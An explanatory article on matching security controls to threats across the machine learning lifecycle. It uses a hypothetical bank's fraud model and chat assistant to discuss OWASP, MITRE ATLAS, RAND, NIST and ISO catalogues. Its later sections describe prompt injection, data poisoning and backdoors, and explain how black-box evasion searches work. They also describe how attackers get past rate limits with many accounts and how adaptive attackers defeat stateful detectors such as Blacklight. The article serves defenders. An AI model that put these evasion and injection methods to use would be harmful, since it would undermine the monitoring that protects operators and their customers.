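# Matching AI security controls to threats across the machine learning lifecycle

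## The machine learning lifecycle, its attack surfaces and the main kinds of control

Machine learning is a way of making software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The resulting model consists of code and a large set of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Banks use these models to detect fraud, and companies of all sorts now use them to answer customers' questions.

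Attackers can target a model at several points in its lifecycle. They can tamper with the training examples, break into the machines where engineers build the model, send it misleading inputs once it is running, or copy its weights. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to make an attack less likely or less harmful. Most controls work against some attacks but not others. For example, limiting how many questions a customer may ask per hour does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a disk. Choosing controls therefore starts with identifying where in the lifecycle an attacker acts and what they can reach there.

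### A bank with two models

A hypothetical bank has trained a model that gives every card payment a fraud score, and it blocks payments that score above a threshold. The bank also runs a chat assistant, which customers can ask why a payment failed. The assistant uses a large language model (a model that reads and writes text) that the bank rents from a supplier instead of training its own. The bank connects this model to help pages, customer messages and some account data.

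The fraud model's lifecycle begins with data collection. The bank gathers several years of payments, labelled to show which ones investigators or customers reported as fraud, and may also buy records from outside. Data engineers and database administrators can access all this data directly. Customers, merchants and fraudsters can influence it indirectly, because their payments, charges and disputes today may become training examples next quarter.

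Development and training come next. They take place in the development environment, which consists of the machines, notebooks, data stores and tools that engineers use to prepare data and train models. There is more to steal or alter at this stage. The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*, part of an open online guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, lists the training data, the separate data for validation and testing, the weights, the hyperparameters (settings that govern the training run) and the documentation of past experiments. The bank must add its code and the passwords that the code uses. Data scientists, the administrators of the cloud account and the automated pipelines that retrain the model overnight all have access. So does any outside software that the team installs, since it usually runs with the permissions of whoever started it.

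At deployment, the bank copies the finished weights to a server and opens an interface through which its payment system can send queries. A query is one input together with the output it returns. Operations staff and the server's accounts can now access the weights. The assistant's weights stay with the supplier, but the bank has related assets of its own. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every customer's question. It also keeps the index from which the software fetches help pages and the access keys its systems use to call the supplier.

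During use, logs record inputs and outputs. A customer never sees the fraud score but learns a little from whether each payment is approved or declined. The same customer can type anything to the assistant and read its full reply. Security staff and developers can read the logs, which contain payment details and anything people have confided in the chat. Investigators then label the new frauds, the bank retrains the fraud model, and the cycle starts again.

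Other schemes divide the lifecycle differently. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has five phases. The last is end of life, when the owner must securely delete data and configuration. This matters to the bank because a forgotten copy of last year's weights is nearly as useful to a thief as the current file.

### Where attackers act

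An attack surface is where an attacker can act on a system. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* sorts threats into those during development, those through use of the model, and other threats to the running system, which are mostly conventional break-ins. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks mainly by whether they occur during training or deployment, and then by what the attacker controls, such as part of the training data, the source code, or only the ability to send queries. It describes attacks that need only queries and no inside knowledge as the most practical, because they go through interfaces that exist for normal use.

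In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, without changing the model itself. For example, a fraudster might vary the amount, time and merchant of a payment until the fraud model no longer flags it.

In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's outputs without permission to train a copy or a competitor on them. The attacker can copy the model's behaviour this way even though the weights never leave the server.

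Training-data extraction also works through queries, but it targets the data the model learned from. If the bank had trained a chat model further on old customer conversations, a stranger might get it to repeat somebody's account number. Membership inference, a milder attack, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set. That can still be harmful if the set is a list of suspected fraudsters.

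In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a language model's input to make the model do what the attacker wants. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat, or hide them in a document or message that the model later reads for someone else.

Data poisoning is an attack on the development stage in which the attacker changes or adds training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Poisoned data can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, the bank's model might score every payment correctly except those with a certain reference text.

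Weight theft occurs when an intruder or insider copies the file that holds the model weights. It can happen in the development environment or on the live server, so it falls under both development threats and conventional break-ins.

Real attacks can combine several of these. In one sequence in the OWASP AI Exchange, an attacker steals a model from the development environment, experiments on the copy to develop an input, and submits that input to the deployed system. At the bank, the fraudster could test thousands of imaginary payments on the stolen copy and send only the one that works. The bank would need to intervene at the theft, because its logs would later contain only a single unremarkable payment, which would not trigger a limit on the number of queries.

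### Four kinds of control and their effects

Usage logging means recording who queried a model, when, with what input and what result. Monitoring means analysing those logs and other signals to detect an attack and trigger a response. ETSI's standard requires operators to log system and user actions ("shall") but only recommends that they analyse the logs ("should"), so a company could satisfy the logging clause without anyone reading the logs.

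Throttling, or rate limiting, caps the number of queries, tokens (the units of text that language models process) or actions allowed in a given time, either for one user or for a whole service. ETSI gives it as an example of a control for developers to use when outsiders can access a model through an interface, because it makes reverse engineering harder.

Access control checks the identity of each person or program and what it may do. Its guiding rule is least privilege, which means that each person, program or model gets only the permissions its task requires. A NIST (2026) discussion draft on securing predictive AI applies this rule by suggesting separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that answers queries and the software that monitors them, with each service account restricted to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

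Secure development practices apply familiar software engineering routines to data science: code review, version tracking, checks on the outside packages a project depends on, and artefact signing. Signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a file so that others can verify its origin and detect later changes. These practices also help establish provenance, a verifiable record of where data, code or a model came from and how it changed.

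A control can prevent an attack, slow it, detect it, or limit its damage. Each kind leaves the defender with different work to do.

Denying the assistant's account permission to read the card database is a preventive control. Without that permission, the assistant can't fetch a card number from the database, whatever instructions are injected.

Controls that only slow an attack are weaker. Suppose an attacker needs 50,000 queries to copy some part of the assistant's behaviour, and the bank allows each account 100 queries an hour. One account would need 500 hours, about three weeks, but ten accounts working in parallel would need just over two days. The cap delays the attack, which helps if someone is monitoring the system in the meantime.

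Detection relies on monitoring, which takes up staff attention. The usual measure of this burden is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate activity that a detector wrongly flags. At 200,000 legitimate queries a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent produces 200 false alarms a day, which staff must either review or choose to ignore.

Controls that limit damage make a successful attack less harmful. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. If the bank discovers poisoned records, for example, it could go back to last month's fraud model, provided it kept that model and knows which data went into it.

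The same control can affect people differently. A login page keeps strangers away from the assistant but doesn't stop a customer with a valid account from sending hostile questions. Any assessment of a control therefore has to specify the attack.

Some risk remains even with all these controls in place, which security specialists call residual risk. ETSI warns developers and operators to expect more of it in AI systems. One reason, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that no one has proved widely used machine learning algorithms secure in the way cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions. Engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work, but a new attack may defeat them.

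### What differs from ordinary software

A team building an ordinary payments website can test it with made-up customer data and keep the real data in the live system, but a fraud model has to learn from real payments to detect real fraud. Because model building needs real data, as the OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* points out, the protection of that data has to extend from the live system to the development environment. Third-party software often runs in the same environment as this sensitive data. A malicious package on a bank data scientist's machine may therefore gain access to years of payments, as well as the source code and passwords it might find on a web developer's laptop. ETSI addresses this risk by requiring dedicated environments for development and tuning, with least privilege inside them, and by confining non-public training data to the training and development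 environments.

Code review can also miss faults that come from data. A reviewer could read every line of the bank's training code and still approve a poisoned model, because the fault is in the training examples. Version tracking has to link the code, configuration, data and resulting model, or nobody can work out later which data produced which behaviour. The OWASP AI Exchange cites a 2023 industry benchmark in which automated tests covered 43 per cent of code on average, against a common recommendation of 80 per cent. It adds that AI teams often neglect such tests because they mistake the model's performance for proof that everything works correctly. But a model with a backdoor can perform well on every test that lacks the trigger. ETSI expects that developers who use public data will discover poisoning only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where the data came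 from.

An attack on a model can use valid queries. The fraudster's trial payment is a real payment, correctly formatted, from a working card, and a question in a distillation attack may be one that any customer could have asked. Such queries differ from ordinary ones in their number, order or purpose, which checking one query at a time does not reveal. Many older attacks on software, by contrast, depend on input that the program should never have accepted, such as database commands in a field meant for a name, and a filter can reject these. Language models also receive content and instructions in the same stream of text, so a customer's letter that the assistant is supposed to summarise can also steer it.

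### Who is responsible for what

How much of this work falls to the bank depends on who made the model and who runs it. For a hosted model such as the one behind the assistant, the supplier operates the model and its servers. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the customer still has to secure its own application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, connected tools' permissions, output handling and monitoring. The bank can decide what the assistant may reach, but it cannot inspect the model's training data. It also has to send its customers' questions to the supplier in readable form, because the model cannot process them otherwise. The supplier can compare traffic across all its customers, while the bank can see only its own traffic.

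If the bank had instead downloaded a model with public weights and run it on its own machines, it would also have to isolate and patch the servers, provide enough capacity, and check that the model file is genuine. A thief would gain little by stealing the weights, since anyone can download them, but the model's builder could still have poisoned it. The bank trained the fraud model itself, so it alone is responsible for the training data, the pipeline, the evaluation and the decision to release. One product can mix these arrangements, so the OWASP AI Exchange advises recording who is responsible for each component.

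Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished AI products, which leave the customer least to secure, and that only those with deep expertise build custom models. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such products, but the advice is consistent with OWASP's account of how security duties accumulate. In every arrangement, Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for usage policies and for deciding who has access. Responsibilities can also be divided much more finely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) describes a controls matrix that divides 247 control objectives among five roles.

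The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a case that could happen at the bank, in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model's maker accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform provider is accountable for isolating each client's processes from those of other clients. The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and for the data access controls that should have kept the chatbot from reaching the records. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could access, and responding to the incident. CoSAI's principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, so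 that no party can shift the blame for an incident to another.

The bank may know which party is accountable without knowing whether that party has done its job. The OWASP AI Exchange says model providers are typically not very open about their security measures. It advises customers to turn any control they cannot apply themselves into a requirement on the supplier, and to check the evidence. If the supplier will not explain how it handles a risk, the bank can accept that risk, add its own protections around the model, or do without the supplier.

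## How published catalogues pair threats with controls

Once the bank knows which components it has to secure itself, it can look up the threats to each one in a published catalogue. Several organisations maintain such catalogues, and most link each attack to the controls that apply to it. The catalogues organise these links differently, and sometimes differ on which control helps against which attack.

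### The OWASP matrix and periodic table

The OWASP AI Exchange arranges threats in a matrix with three columns. The first lists the asset and the kind of harm, such as loss of training data confidentiality. The second lists the attack surface and its lifecycle stage, and the third lists the threat. A longer version, the "periodic table of AI security", adds a column of controls.

OWASP's periodic table has 18 rows. Seven concern the integrity of the model's behaviour: two kinds of prompt injection, evasion, and four ways of poisoning a model or its data. Three concern leaks of training data, and three concern theft of the model. The other five cover overloading the model, leaks of users' inputs, harmful code in the model's output, and conventional attacks on the running system and the development environment.

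A reader starts with the harm, such as somebody learning whose payments went into the bank's fraud model. An attacker might find this out by querying the model. For that route, OWASP lists monitoring, throttling and access control, along with measures such as hiding the model's confidence scores. An attacker might also break into the development environment and copy the data, for which the table instead lists a secure development environment and separate storage for sensitive data. Both rows include limits on the data, such as collecting less and deleting it sooner, because data the bank no longer holds can't leak by either route.

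One group of controls, which OWASP calls "limiting unwanted behaviour", appears in all seven rows on model behaviour, whatever the attack surface. The group includes human oversight and least privilege for the model. These controls limit the damage whether an injected instruction or poisoned training data caused the misbehaviour.

### Model theft in three rows

The table has a column for the attack surface because the controls can depend on it. The three rows for model theft have the same asset and harm, but completely different controls.

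| Attack surface | What the attacker does | Controls that OWASP lists |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the deployed model | Collects inputs and outputs to build a copy | Monitoring, throttling, model access control, detection of suspicious series of inputs |
| The server holding the deployed model | Breaks in and copies the model | Runtime model confidentiality, model obfuscation |
| The development environment | Copies the model there | Development environment security, data segregation, federated learning |

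A distillation attack needs many answers from the model, so a control that counts or compares queries can help defend against it. An intruder who copies the weights from the server may never send a query, so the bank also needs runtime model confidentiality, which means protecting the weights while the model is in service. One way is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its memory hidden from the rest of the machine. Obfuscation makes a copied model harder to understand or reuse.

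In OWASP's *Input threats*, "model access control" covers only who may query the model, though the name sounds as if it applies to all three rows. Permissions on the stored file belong to the controls in the other two rows. A bank that put a login page in front of its assistant and then marked access control as done would have protected only the query interface.

Federated learning is a stranger control to list under model theft. It lets several organisations or devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data. That can reduce the harm from a break-in at a central data store, but ordinary federated learning also sends a copy of the model to every participant, so it does little to protect the weights. OWASP lists the same three development controls in five rows, including the one for leaked training data, where federated learning makes more sense. It may appear under model theft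 only because it is part of that group.

### Throttling in six rows

The table can also be read from a control to the threats it addresses. Throttling appears in six of the 18 rows: direct prompt injection, evasion, disclosure of training data in outputs, model inversion and membership inference (a single row), theft through queries, and resource exhaustion. (Model inversion means reconstructing training data from a model's outputs.) In all six, the attacker sends queries to the deployed model. The table doesn't list throttling for any development threat, since a person who edits training records or copies a file does not use the interface that throttling limits.

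In OWASP's catalogue, indirect prompt injection is the one threat through model use whose row does not list rate limiting. The row also omits monitoring and model access control. In this attack, the instructions arrive in a document that the model reads for an authorised user. The attacker may not have an account, and one request can be enough. OWASP instead lists input segregation, which means keeping untrusted text apart from instructions, along with filters for injected prompts and limits on what the model can do.

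Monitoring, throttling and model access control always appear together in the table, so it is little help to a team that can afford only one of them this year. OWASP separates them in its detailed guidance. Access control reduces the number of people who can attack and ties each query to an identity, throttling slows attackers' experiments, and monitoring lets staff notice and respond. Grouping them also makes practical sense, because a per-user limit works only if the system can tell users apart, and OWASP wants every breach of a limit to create a log entry that can start an investigation.

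The entries change between editions. An older edition of OWASP's table listed throttling in five rows but not in the row for direct prompt injection, where it was added later. That addition is debatable. Throttling slows an attacker who has to try many wordings, but it does not affect one who already has a working one, and OWASP's guidance names prompt injection as an example of an attack that can succeed in a single try.

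### Mappings that start elsewhere

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, builds its ATLAS catalogue around the attacker's behaviour. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, defines tactics as the attacker's goals at each stage, techniques as the methods, and mitigations as defensive measures tied to specific techniques. This structure suits an analyst who has just seen an intruder do something and wants to know what usually counters it. The OWASP matrix is easier to use for someone who knows what the organisation most needs to protect.

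ATLAS also includes case studies and grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grade "feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. These grades help a bank decide how seriously to take an attack, but they don't measure how well the linked mitigations work.

The version matters because ATLAS grows quickly. MITRE counted 66 techniques and 26 mitigations in September 2025, and Vectra AI reports 84 techniques by November and version 5.4.0 in February 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a research phase that ended with the April 2026 updates added at least 45 techniques and sub-techniques and at least 10 mitigations. One mitigation can counter several techniques, so the smaller number of new mitigations does not mean that defence is falling behind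 at that rate. MITRE now publishes updates monthly, so a company that cites ATLAS in a security review should record which release it used.

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the research organisation RAND, starts with controls and matches them to threats. It has a table of actions for each lifecycle phase, listing the threats each action mitigates, with a sentence explaining why. For example, it recommends isolating the training environment to mitigate model stealing, among other threats, because isolation reduces unauthorised access and limits the effect of a compromised component. An engineer can challenge a pairing more easily when the table gives a reason than when it only has a tick.

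Written reasons also make inconsistencies easier to find. For example, RAND recommends least privilege for model repositories and training environments, and its explanation mentions theft of data or models. The list of threats beside that explanation includes data poisoning but no form of model theft.

RAND and OWASP disagree more about throttling. RAND links limits on requests per source to denial of service, excessive use of resources and abuse of sensitive business processes. OWASP links them to model stealing, evasion and the extraction of training data, but RAND does not. RAND explains the limits as a way to keep the service available, which is the traditional reason websites use them. OWASP adds that they slow the experiments that many attacks on models require. That reasoning is sound for attacks that need many queries, so a company that relied on RAND's tables alone would probably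 undervalue throttling.

RAND links monitoring to more threats, though unevenly. It links regular monitoring of interactions with the model to 19 threats for AI built into a company's internal products, but to only nine for external products, although it words the recommendation identically. The external list omits model inversion, even though an external product exposes the model to far more strangers who might try it. RAND's brief explanations do not account for the difference.

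NIST has two relevant projects. Its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, discusses mitigations and their known weaknesses in prose, so it is slower to consult than a table but shows more clearly when a defence fails. The 2026 discussion draft on predictive AI belongs to a separate series of control overlays. An overlay selects the relevant controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to a particular type of system. Overlays should suit a bank whose auditors already use SP 800-53, because the AI work fits into existing procedures.

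A team that uses several of these catalogues has to translate between their terms. For instance, OWASP uses "model exfiltration" for what RAND calls "model stealing". The OWASP AI Exchange has a project to map its entries to NIST, ATLAS and ETSI, and its roadmap lists this project among the priorities for a major update before summer 2026.

### Gaps in general security standards

OWASP compares each of its controls with ISO 27002, an international catalogue of general information security controls that many companies already follow. ISO 27002 fully covers access control, including managing identities and access rights. It also covers logging and monitoring, but OWASP notes that it gives no details of the patterns that attacks on AI produce, such as a long series of slightly altered inputs. A bank's existing monitoring software could therefore record every query to the fraud model but have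 no rule for recognising an attempt to map the model's threshold.

OWASP finds no control for throttling in ISO 27002, so an organisation could follow the entire standard and still allow unlimited queries to its model. It may have rate limits to keep its website running, but those limits may be far too high to hinder an attack that needs only a few thousand queries.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers system operation and monitoring. OWASP considers that coverage complete but very abstract. Neither standard helps an engineer much in choosing which events to look for or when to raise an alarm.

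### ISO/IEC 27090, prEN 18282 and the EU AI Act

On 14 October 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a newer international standard that deals directly with AI attacks. It gives organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems guidance on the consequences of threats and on how to detect and mitigate them throughout the lifecycle. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on a website about this family of standards, reports that the standard has about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats. One chapter covers how mitigations interact with threats and with one another, and an annex maps attacks to lifecycle stages and assets, much as the OWASP matrix does.

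The same commentary criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. The neglect of insiders would matter to the bank, whose data scientists and administrators can reach the fraud model's weights without breaking in.

In Europe, the main legal duty comes from Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article does not specify particular controls, so each provider must decide whether a control such as throttling is appropriate.

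Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 would probably not apply to the bank's fraud model, but it would apply to a loan-scoring model built in the same development environment. The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so providers should check the latest version of the law for the date.

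The draft standard prEN 18282 is supposed to turn Article 15 into more specific requirements. Its scope, as reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, repeats the article's list of attacks almost word for word. If the Commission formally adopts the finished standard as a reference for the Act, providers who follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry from the German standards body DIN, adds that the draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. The bank would need other standards for tasks such as patching the server that holds its loan-scoring model.

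CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a public comment period of 15 May to 14 July 2026. A formal vote would normally follow, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the European standards bodies skip that vote for AI standards if the response to the enquiry is positive. The committee then leaves the comments for the next version. This speeds up publication, but providers may have to work with a first edition with known faults still uncorrected.

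These documents are less independent than they look. The OWASP AI Exchange reports that it contributed 70 pages each to ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, and its founder, Rob van der Veer, works on both standards. This may help companies through more consistent terminology. However, if OWASP misjudged a control, the same mistake could appear in all three documents, and a reader might take the repetition for confirmation.

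### What a tick leaves out

An entry in a control table means that someone considers the control relevant to the threat, but it does not show how much the control helps. For example, throttling is listed the same way for resource exhaustion, which it directly limits, and for direct prompt injection, where it may have no effect.

The missing information can change a decision. OWASP gives an example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries. At one query per minute, the attack takes about a week, which gives staff time to notice. At 60 queries per minute, it takes less than three hours and could finish before staff arrive at work. Both systems would get the same tick for throttling. An attacker who develops a misleading input on a similar model may need no trial queries on the target.

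Most entries in the OWASP and RAND tables rest on expert judgement, not on measurements such as the share of attacks that a control stopped in a test. Those judgements can be good, but the disagreement over throttling and the two different lists for monitoring show how much they can vary. The tables also omit costs. OWASP warns that many controls are expensive and that some reduce a model's accuracy, particularly those that alter training. A company that chose controls to get as many ticks as possible could end up with a worse model and little extra protection.

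MITRE has had the same problem with ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Security teams often colour in the techniques their tools can detect, and the resulting chart can look reassuring even if attackers can easily evade the detection. MITRE's *Blog Posts* describe a newer method that measures how fully a team has implemented its detection and how good that detection is. Teams that use ATLAS or the OWASP table need similar measurements.

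### A short risk analysis for the fraud model

These tables can be defended on the grounds that nobody should use them as checklists. The OWASP AI Exchange provides a risk analysis to go with its table. It begins with questions that remove irrelevant threats, then estimates the likelihood and impact of the rest. The organisation chooses controls only after these steps, weighing their cost against their effectiveness. The guide's example is model inversion, which needs no defence if the training data isn't sensitive. According to the guide, organisations commonly protect against threats of no consequence.

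The bank could use the questions to rule out prompt injection and harmful code in the output, because its fraud model does not generate text. It trains and runs the model itself, so it has to consider poisoning during development and tampering with the live model. Because the training data is sensitive, the bank also has to consider leaks from the development environment, as well as membership inference if the data identifies suspected fraudsters. Evasion is relevant because someone may want to manipulate the model's classifications. So is model theft, since a fraudster could use a stolen copy to test ways of evading the model without the bank noticing.

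The next step is to estimate how likely each threat is. OWASP contrasts a spammer, who gains from fooling a filter, with a patient, who normally has nothing to gain from a wrong diagnosis. Card fraudsters resemble the spammer because they have a financial motive and plenty of opportunities to submit payments. The bank would therefore rate evasion as likely and put it near the top of its list. Membership inference through the live system would probably rank lower, because customers see only whether a payment went through.

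The table lists throttling as a control for evasion, but according to OWASP's guidance, rate limits may be impractical for real-time fraud detection. The bank can't refuse to score a payment just because the model has received too many requests. It could instead limit the number of declined attempts on each card and watch for a series of small changes in amount or merchant. It would also have to protect the model's weights in the development environment and on the server, because neither measure would detect an attacker testing inputs on a stolen copy.

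The bank must then decide whether each control is worth its cost. Suppose evasion costs it €600,000 a year, and a new monitoring system would cost €100,000 a year. If the system prevented half the losses, it would save €300,000, three times its cost. If it prevented a tenth, it would save only €60,000, and the bank might do better to spend the money elsewhere or accept the risk. The bank can't tell from the periodic table which of these estimates is closer to the truth. OWASP recommends testing controls in a simulation and adjusting them with results from real use, so the bank would need to run trial attacks against its own model before it could estimate the share of losses prevented.

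## Searching for inputs that fool a classifier

The bank put evasion near the top of its list of threats to its fraud model, and the OWASP table lists throttling and monitoring among the controls for it. Attackers usually search for a misleading input before the attack, and both controls act on that search. How much they help depends on how many queries the search takes and whether the attacker has to send them to the bank.

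### Why the search takes many queries

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. If the inputs are pictured as points on a map, the decision boundary is the border between categories. An evasion attack moves an input across this border while keeping it useful to the attacker. For example, an altered fraudulent payment must still bring in money, and an altered photograph must still look normal to a person.

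An attacker who has the model's weights can find which way the border lies by calculating the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error. A black-box attacker, who can only send queries, has to estimate the gradient from the model's answers. Testing each part separately would be slow, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. In many attacks, the attacker instead sends a batch of copies of the image, each with different random noise added throughout, and works out from the answers which noise patterns helped. The attacker then changes the image slightly in the direction of those patterns and repeats the process.

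*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that the noisy batches make up 96 per cent of the queries in HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), a widely studied method that needs only the model's final answer. The queries in each batch differ only slightly from one another. A defender can therefore limit how fast queries arrive or look for similar ones.

### Token buckets, user limits and service-wide caps

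Services often limit the rate of queries with a token bucket. Each account has a counter, the bucket, that holds up to *b* tokens (unrelated to the tokens that language models process) and gains *r* per minute until it is full. Every query uses one token, and when none are left the service refuses further queries or makes them wait. In *t* minutes, an account can send at most *b* + *rt* queries. With *b* = 20 and *r* = 1, a customer of a photo-sorting service could upload 20 pictures at once and then continue at one per minute.

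Some services count queries per clock hour. With a limit of 60, a user could send 60 queries just before eleven o'clock and another 60 just after. A sliding window, which counts queries from the previous 60 minutes, prevents this.

OWASP recommends limiting each user's queries and also capping the total across the service, in case attackers use several accounts. Where users don't log in, it suggests telling them apart by network address or device characteristics, though an attacker can change both.

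A service-wide cap has to leave room for legitimate customers. Suppose the photo service receives 200,000 legitimate queries a day, about 139 a minute, and caps total traffic at 300 a minute to allow for busy periods. An attacker with enough accounts could use the remaining 161 a minute to send 10,000 queries in about an hour. A lower cap would slow the attacker further but would also turn customers away at busy times.

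### The delay formula

The delay that a per-user limit imposes is

T = N / (k r),

where N is the number of queries the attack needs, k is the number of accounts, and r is the number of queries each account may send per unit of time. In OWASP's example of 10,000 queries at one per minute, a single account needs about 167 hours. With 100 accounts the attack takes 100 minutes.

The formula holds only if the accounts can share the work. With a method such as HSJA they largely can, because the noisy versions in a batch can be sent without waiting for the classifier's answers to the others. The formula also leaves out the permits already in the buckets. With 20 permits each, 100 accounts can send 2,000 queries immediately, which cuts the attack to 80 minutes. An attacker with 500 such accounts could send all 10,000 queries at once.

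Attackers can get around a per-user limit by opening more accounts, so the limit is only as effective as the obstacles to doing so. OWASP suggests identity verification, multifactor authentication and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups). A bank that checks every customer's identity can enforce a limit more effectively than a free website can, although some attackers control large pools of fraudulent accounts.

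### How many queries attacks need

OWASP gives rough estimates of N for several types of attack, so that operators can judge whether a limit would cause a useful delay.

| Attack | Queries needed, according to OWASP |
|---|---|
| Evasion or model inversion, with no knowledge of the model | Thousands |
| Evasion or model inversion, with full knowledge of the model | Typically about a tenth as many |
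| Adversarial patch (a small, localised change, such as a sticker on a road sign) | Tens |
| Transfer attack, prepared on a similar model | None on the target |
| Membership inference | From one upwards, depending on how many people the attacker wants to check |
| Copying a model through its outputs | Depends on the variety of possible inputs |
| Prompt injection or extraction of sensitive training data | Dozens to hundreds, but ready-made inputs may work without trial and error |

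The estimate for attackers with full knowledge needs some care, because someone who holds the weights can run those queries on a private computer.

Measured query counts support the figure of "thousands" for evasion, but they vary widely. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran five published attacks against image classifiers, allowing each attack up to 100,000 queries to make the model assign a picture to a particular wrong category. The table shows the median number of queries for small CIFAR-10 images (32 by 32 pixels) and larger ImageNet images (224 by 224).

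| Attack | Information the model returns | Small images | Larger images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | Scores | 760 | 3,066 |
| HSJA | Final answer only | 957 | 12,625 |
| NES, score version | Scores | 1,961 | 10,213 |
| Boundary Attack | Final answer only | 2,076 | 69,509 |
| NES, label version | Final answer only | 6,447 | Most runs unfinished at 100,000 |

At one query per minute, a single account would need about 13 hours for the shortest of these median attacks and 48 days for the longest completed one. With 100 accounts, these attacks would take between 8 minutes and 12 hours. An operator who tests a rate limit against only one attack could badly misjudge how long it delays attackers.

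Attacks have also come to need fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for small query budgets, including budgets below 100. It uses prior knowledge of image models' weaknesses to choose a promising starting direction before it sends any queries. It aims for any wrong answer, which is easier than forcing a particular one, so its query counts are not directly comparable with those from 2020. Still, where 100 queries are enough, a limit of one query per minute delays even an attacker with a single account by less than two hours.

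### Detecting a series of similar queries

Checking inputs one at a time often misses evasion, so some detectors store past inputs and look for groups that are suspiciously similar. OWASP advises comparing each query with many earlier ones, because an attacker can hide a search by sending unrelated queries in between.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their detector keeps a history for each account, uses a neural network to measure how similar a new image is to the closest earlier ones, and bans the account if the images are too similar. An attacker who has other accounts can continue the attack from those.

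Blacklight, the system that Li, Shan and colleagues built, compares queries from all users together. Comparing one photograph with a million earlier ones pixel by pixel took the group 23 minutes, so the system uses short fingerprints instead:

1. It rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, which removes very small differences.
2. It lays the pixel values out in a row and takes every overlapping segment of 20 or 50 values. A one-way hash function converts each segment into a number from which nobody can feasibly recover the segment. The defender mixes in a secret value so that outsiders can't calculate the same numbers.
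3. It keeps 50 of these numbers, chosen by size, as the image's fingerprint.
4. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query, it flags the new query and refuses to answer.

A small alteration affects only the segments that contain it, so two versions of a photograph usually share most of their fingerprint. Searching 100,000 stored fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and storing a million takes about two gigabytes.

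In tests on four image collections, Blacklight detected every attack. On average, it flagged four of the five methods within seven queries, but took up to 48 to flag the Boundary Attack. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary test images. When the system refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. In the same group's tests on small images, the 2019 detector flagged fewer than 2 per cent of attack queries, partly because it clears its history after each detection. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded in 78 to 100 per cent of cases.

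Blacklight also has to clear its store periodically, so a patient attacker could stop after each refusal and resume after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest attack in a simulation on small images needed 1,125 queries spread over 1,092 days. The detector thus limits the attacker to roughly one useful query per day. Extra accounts would speed up the attack under a per-user limit, but not here, because Blacklight pools queries from all accounts.

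### Adaptive attackers and false alarms

Li, Shan and colleagues also tried several ways of evading Blacklight, with little success, but later attackers did much better. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four similarity detectors, including Blacklight, against attackers who adapt to the detector's responses. The best attacks' success rate rose from almost zero to almost 100 per cent, partly because an attacker can infer from a refusal that the detector considered two inputs too similar. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their 2026 attacks.

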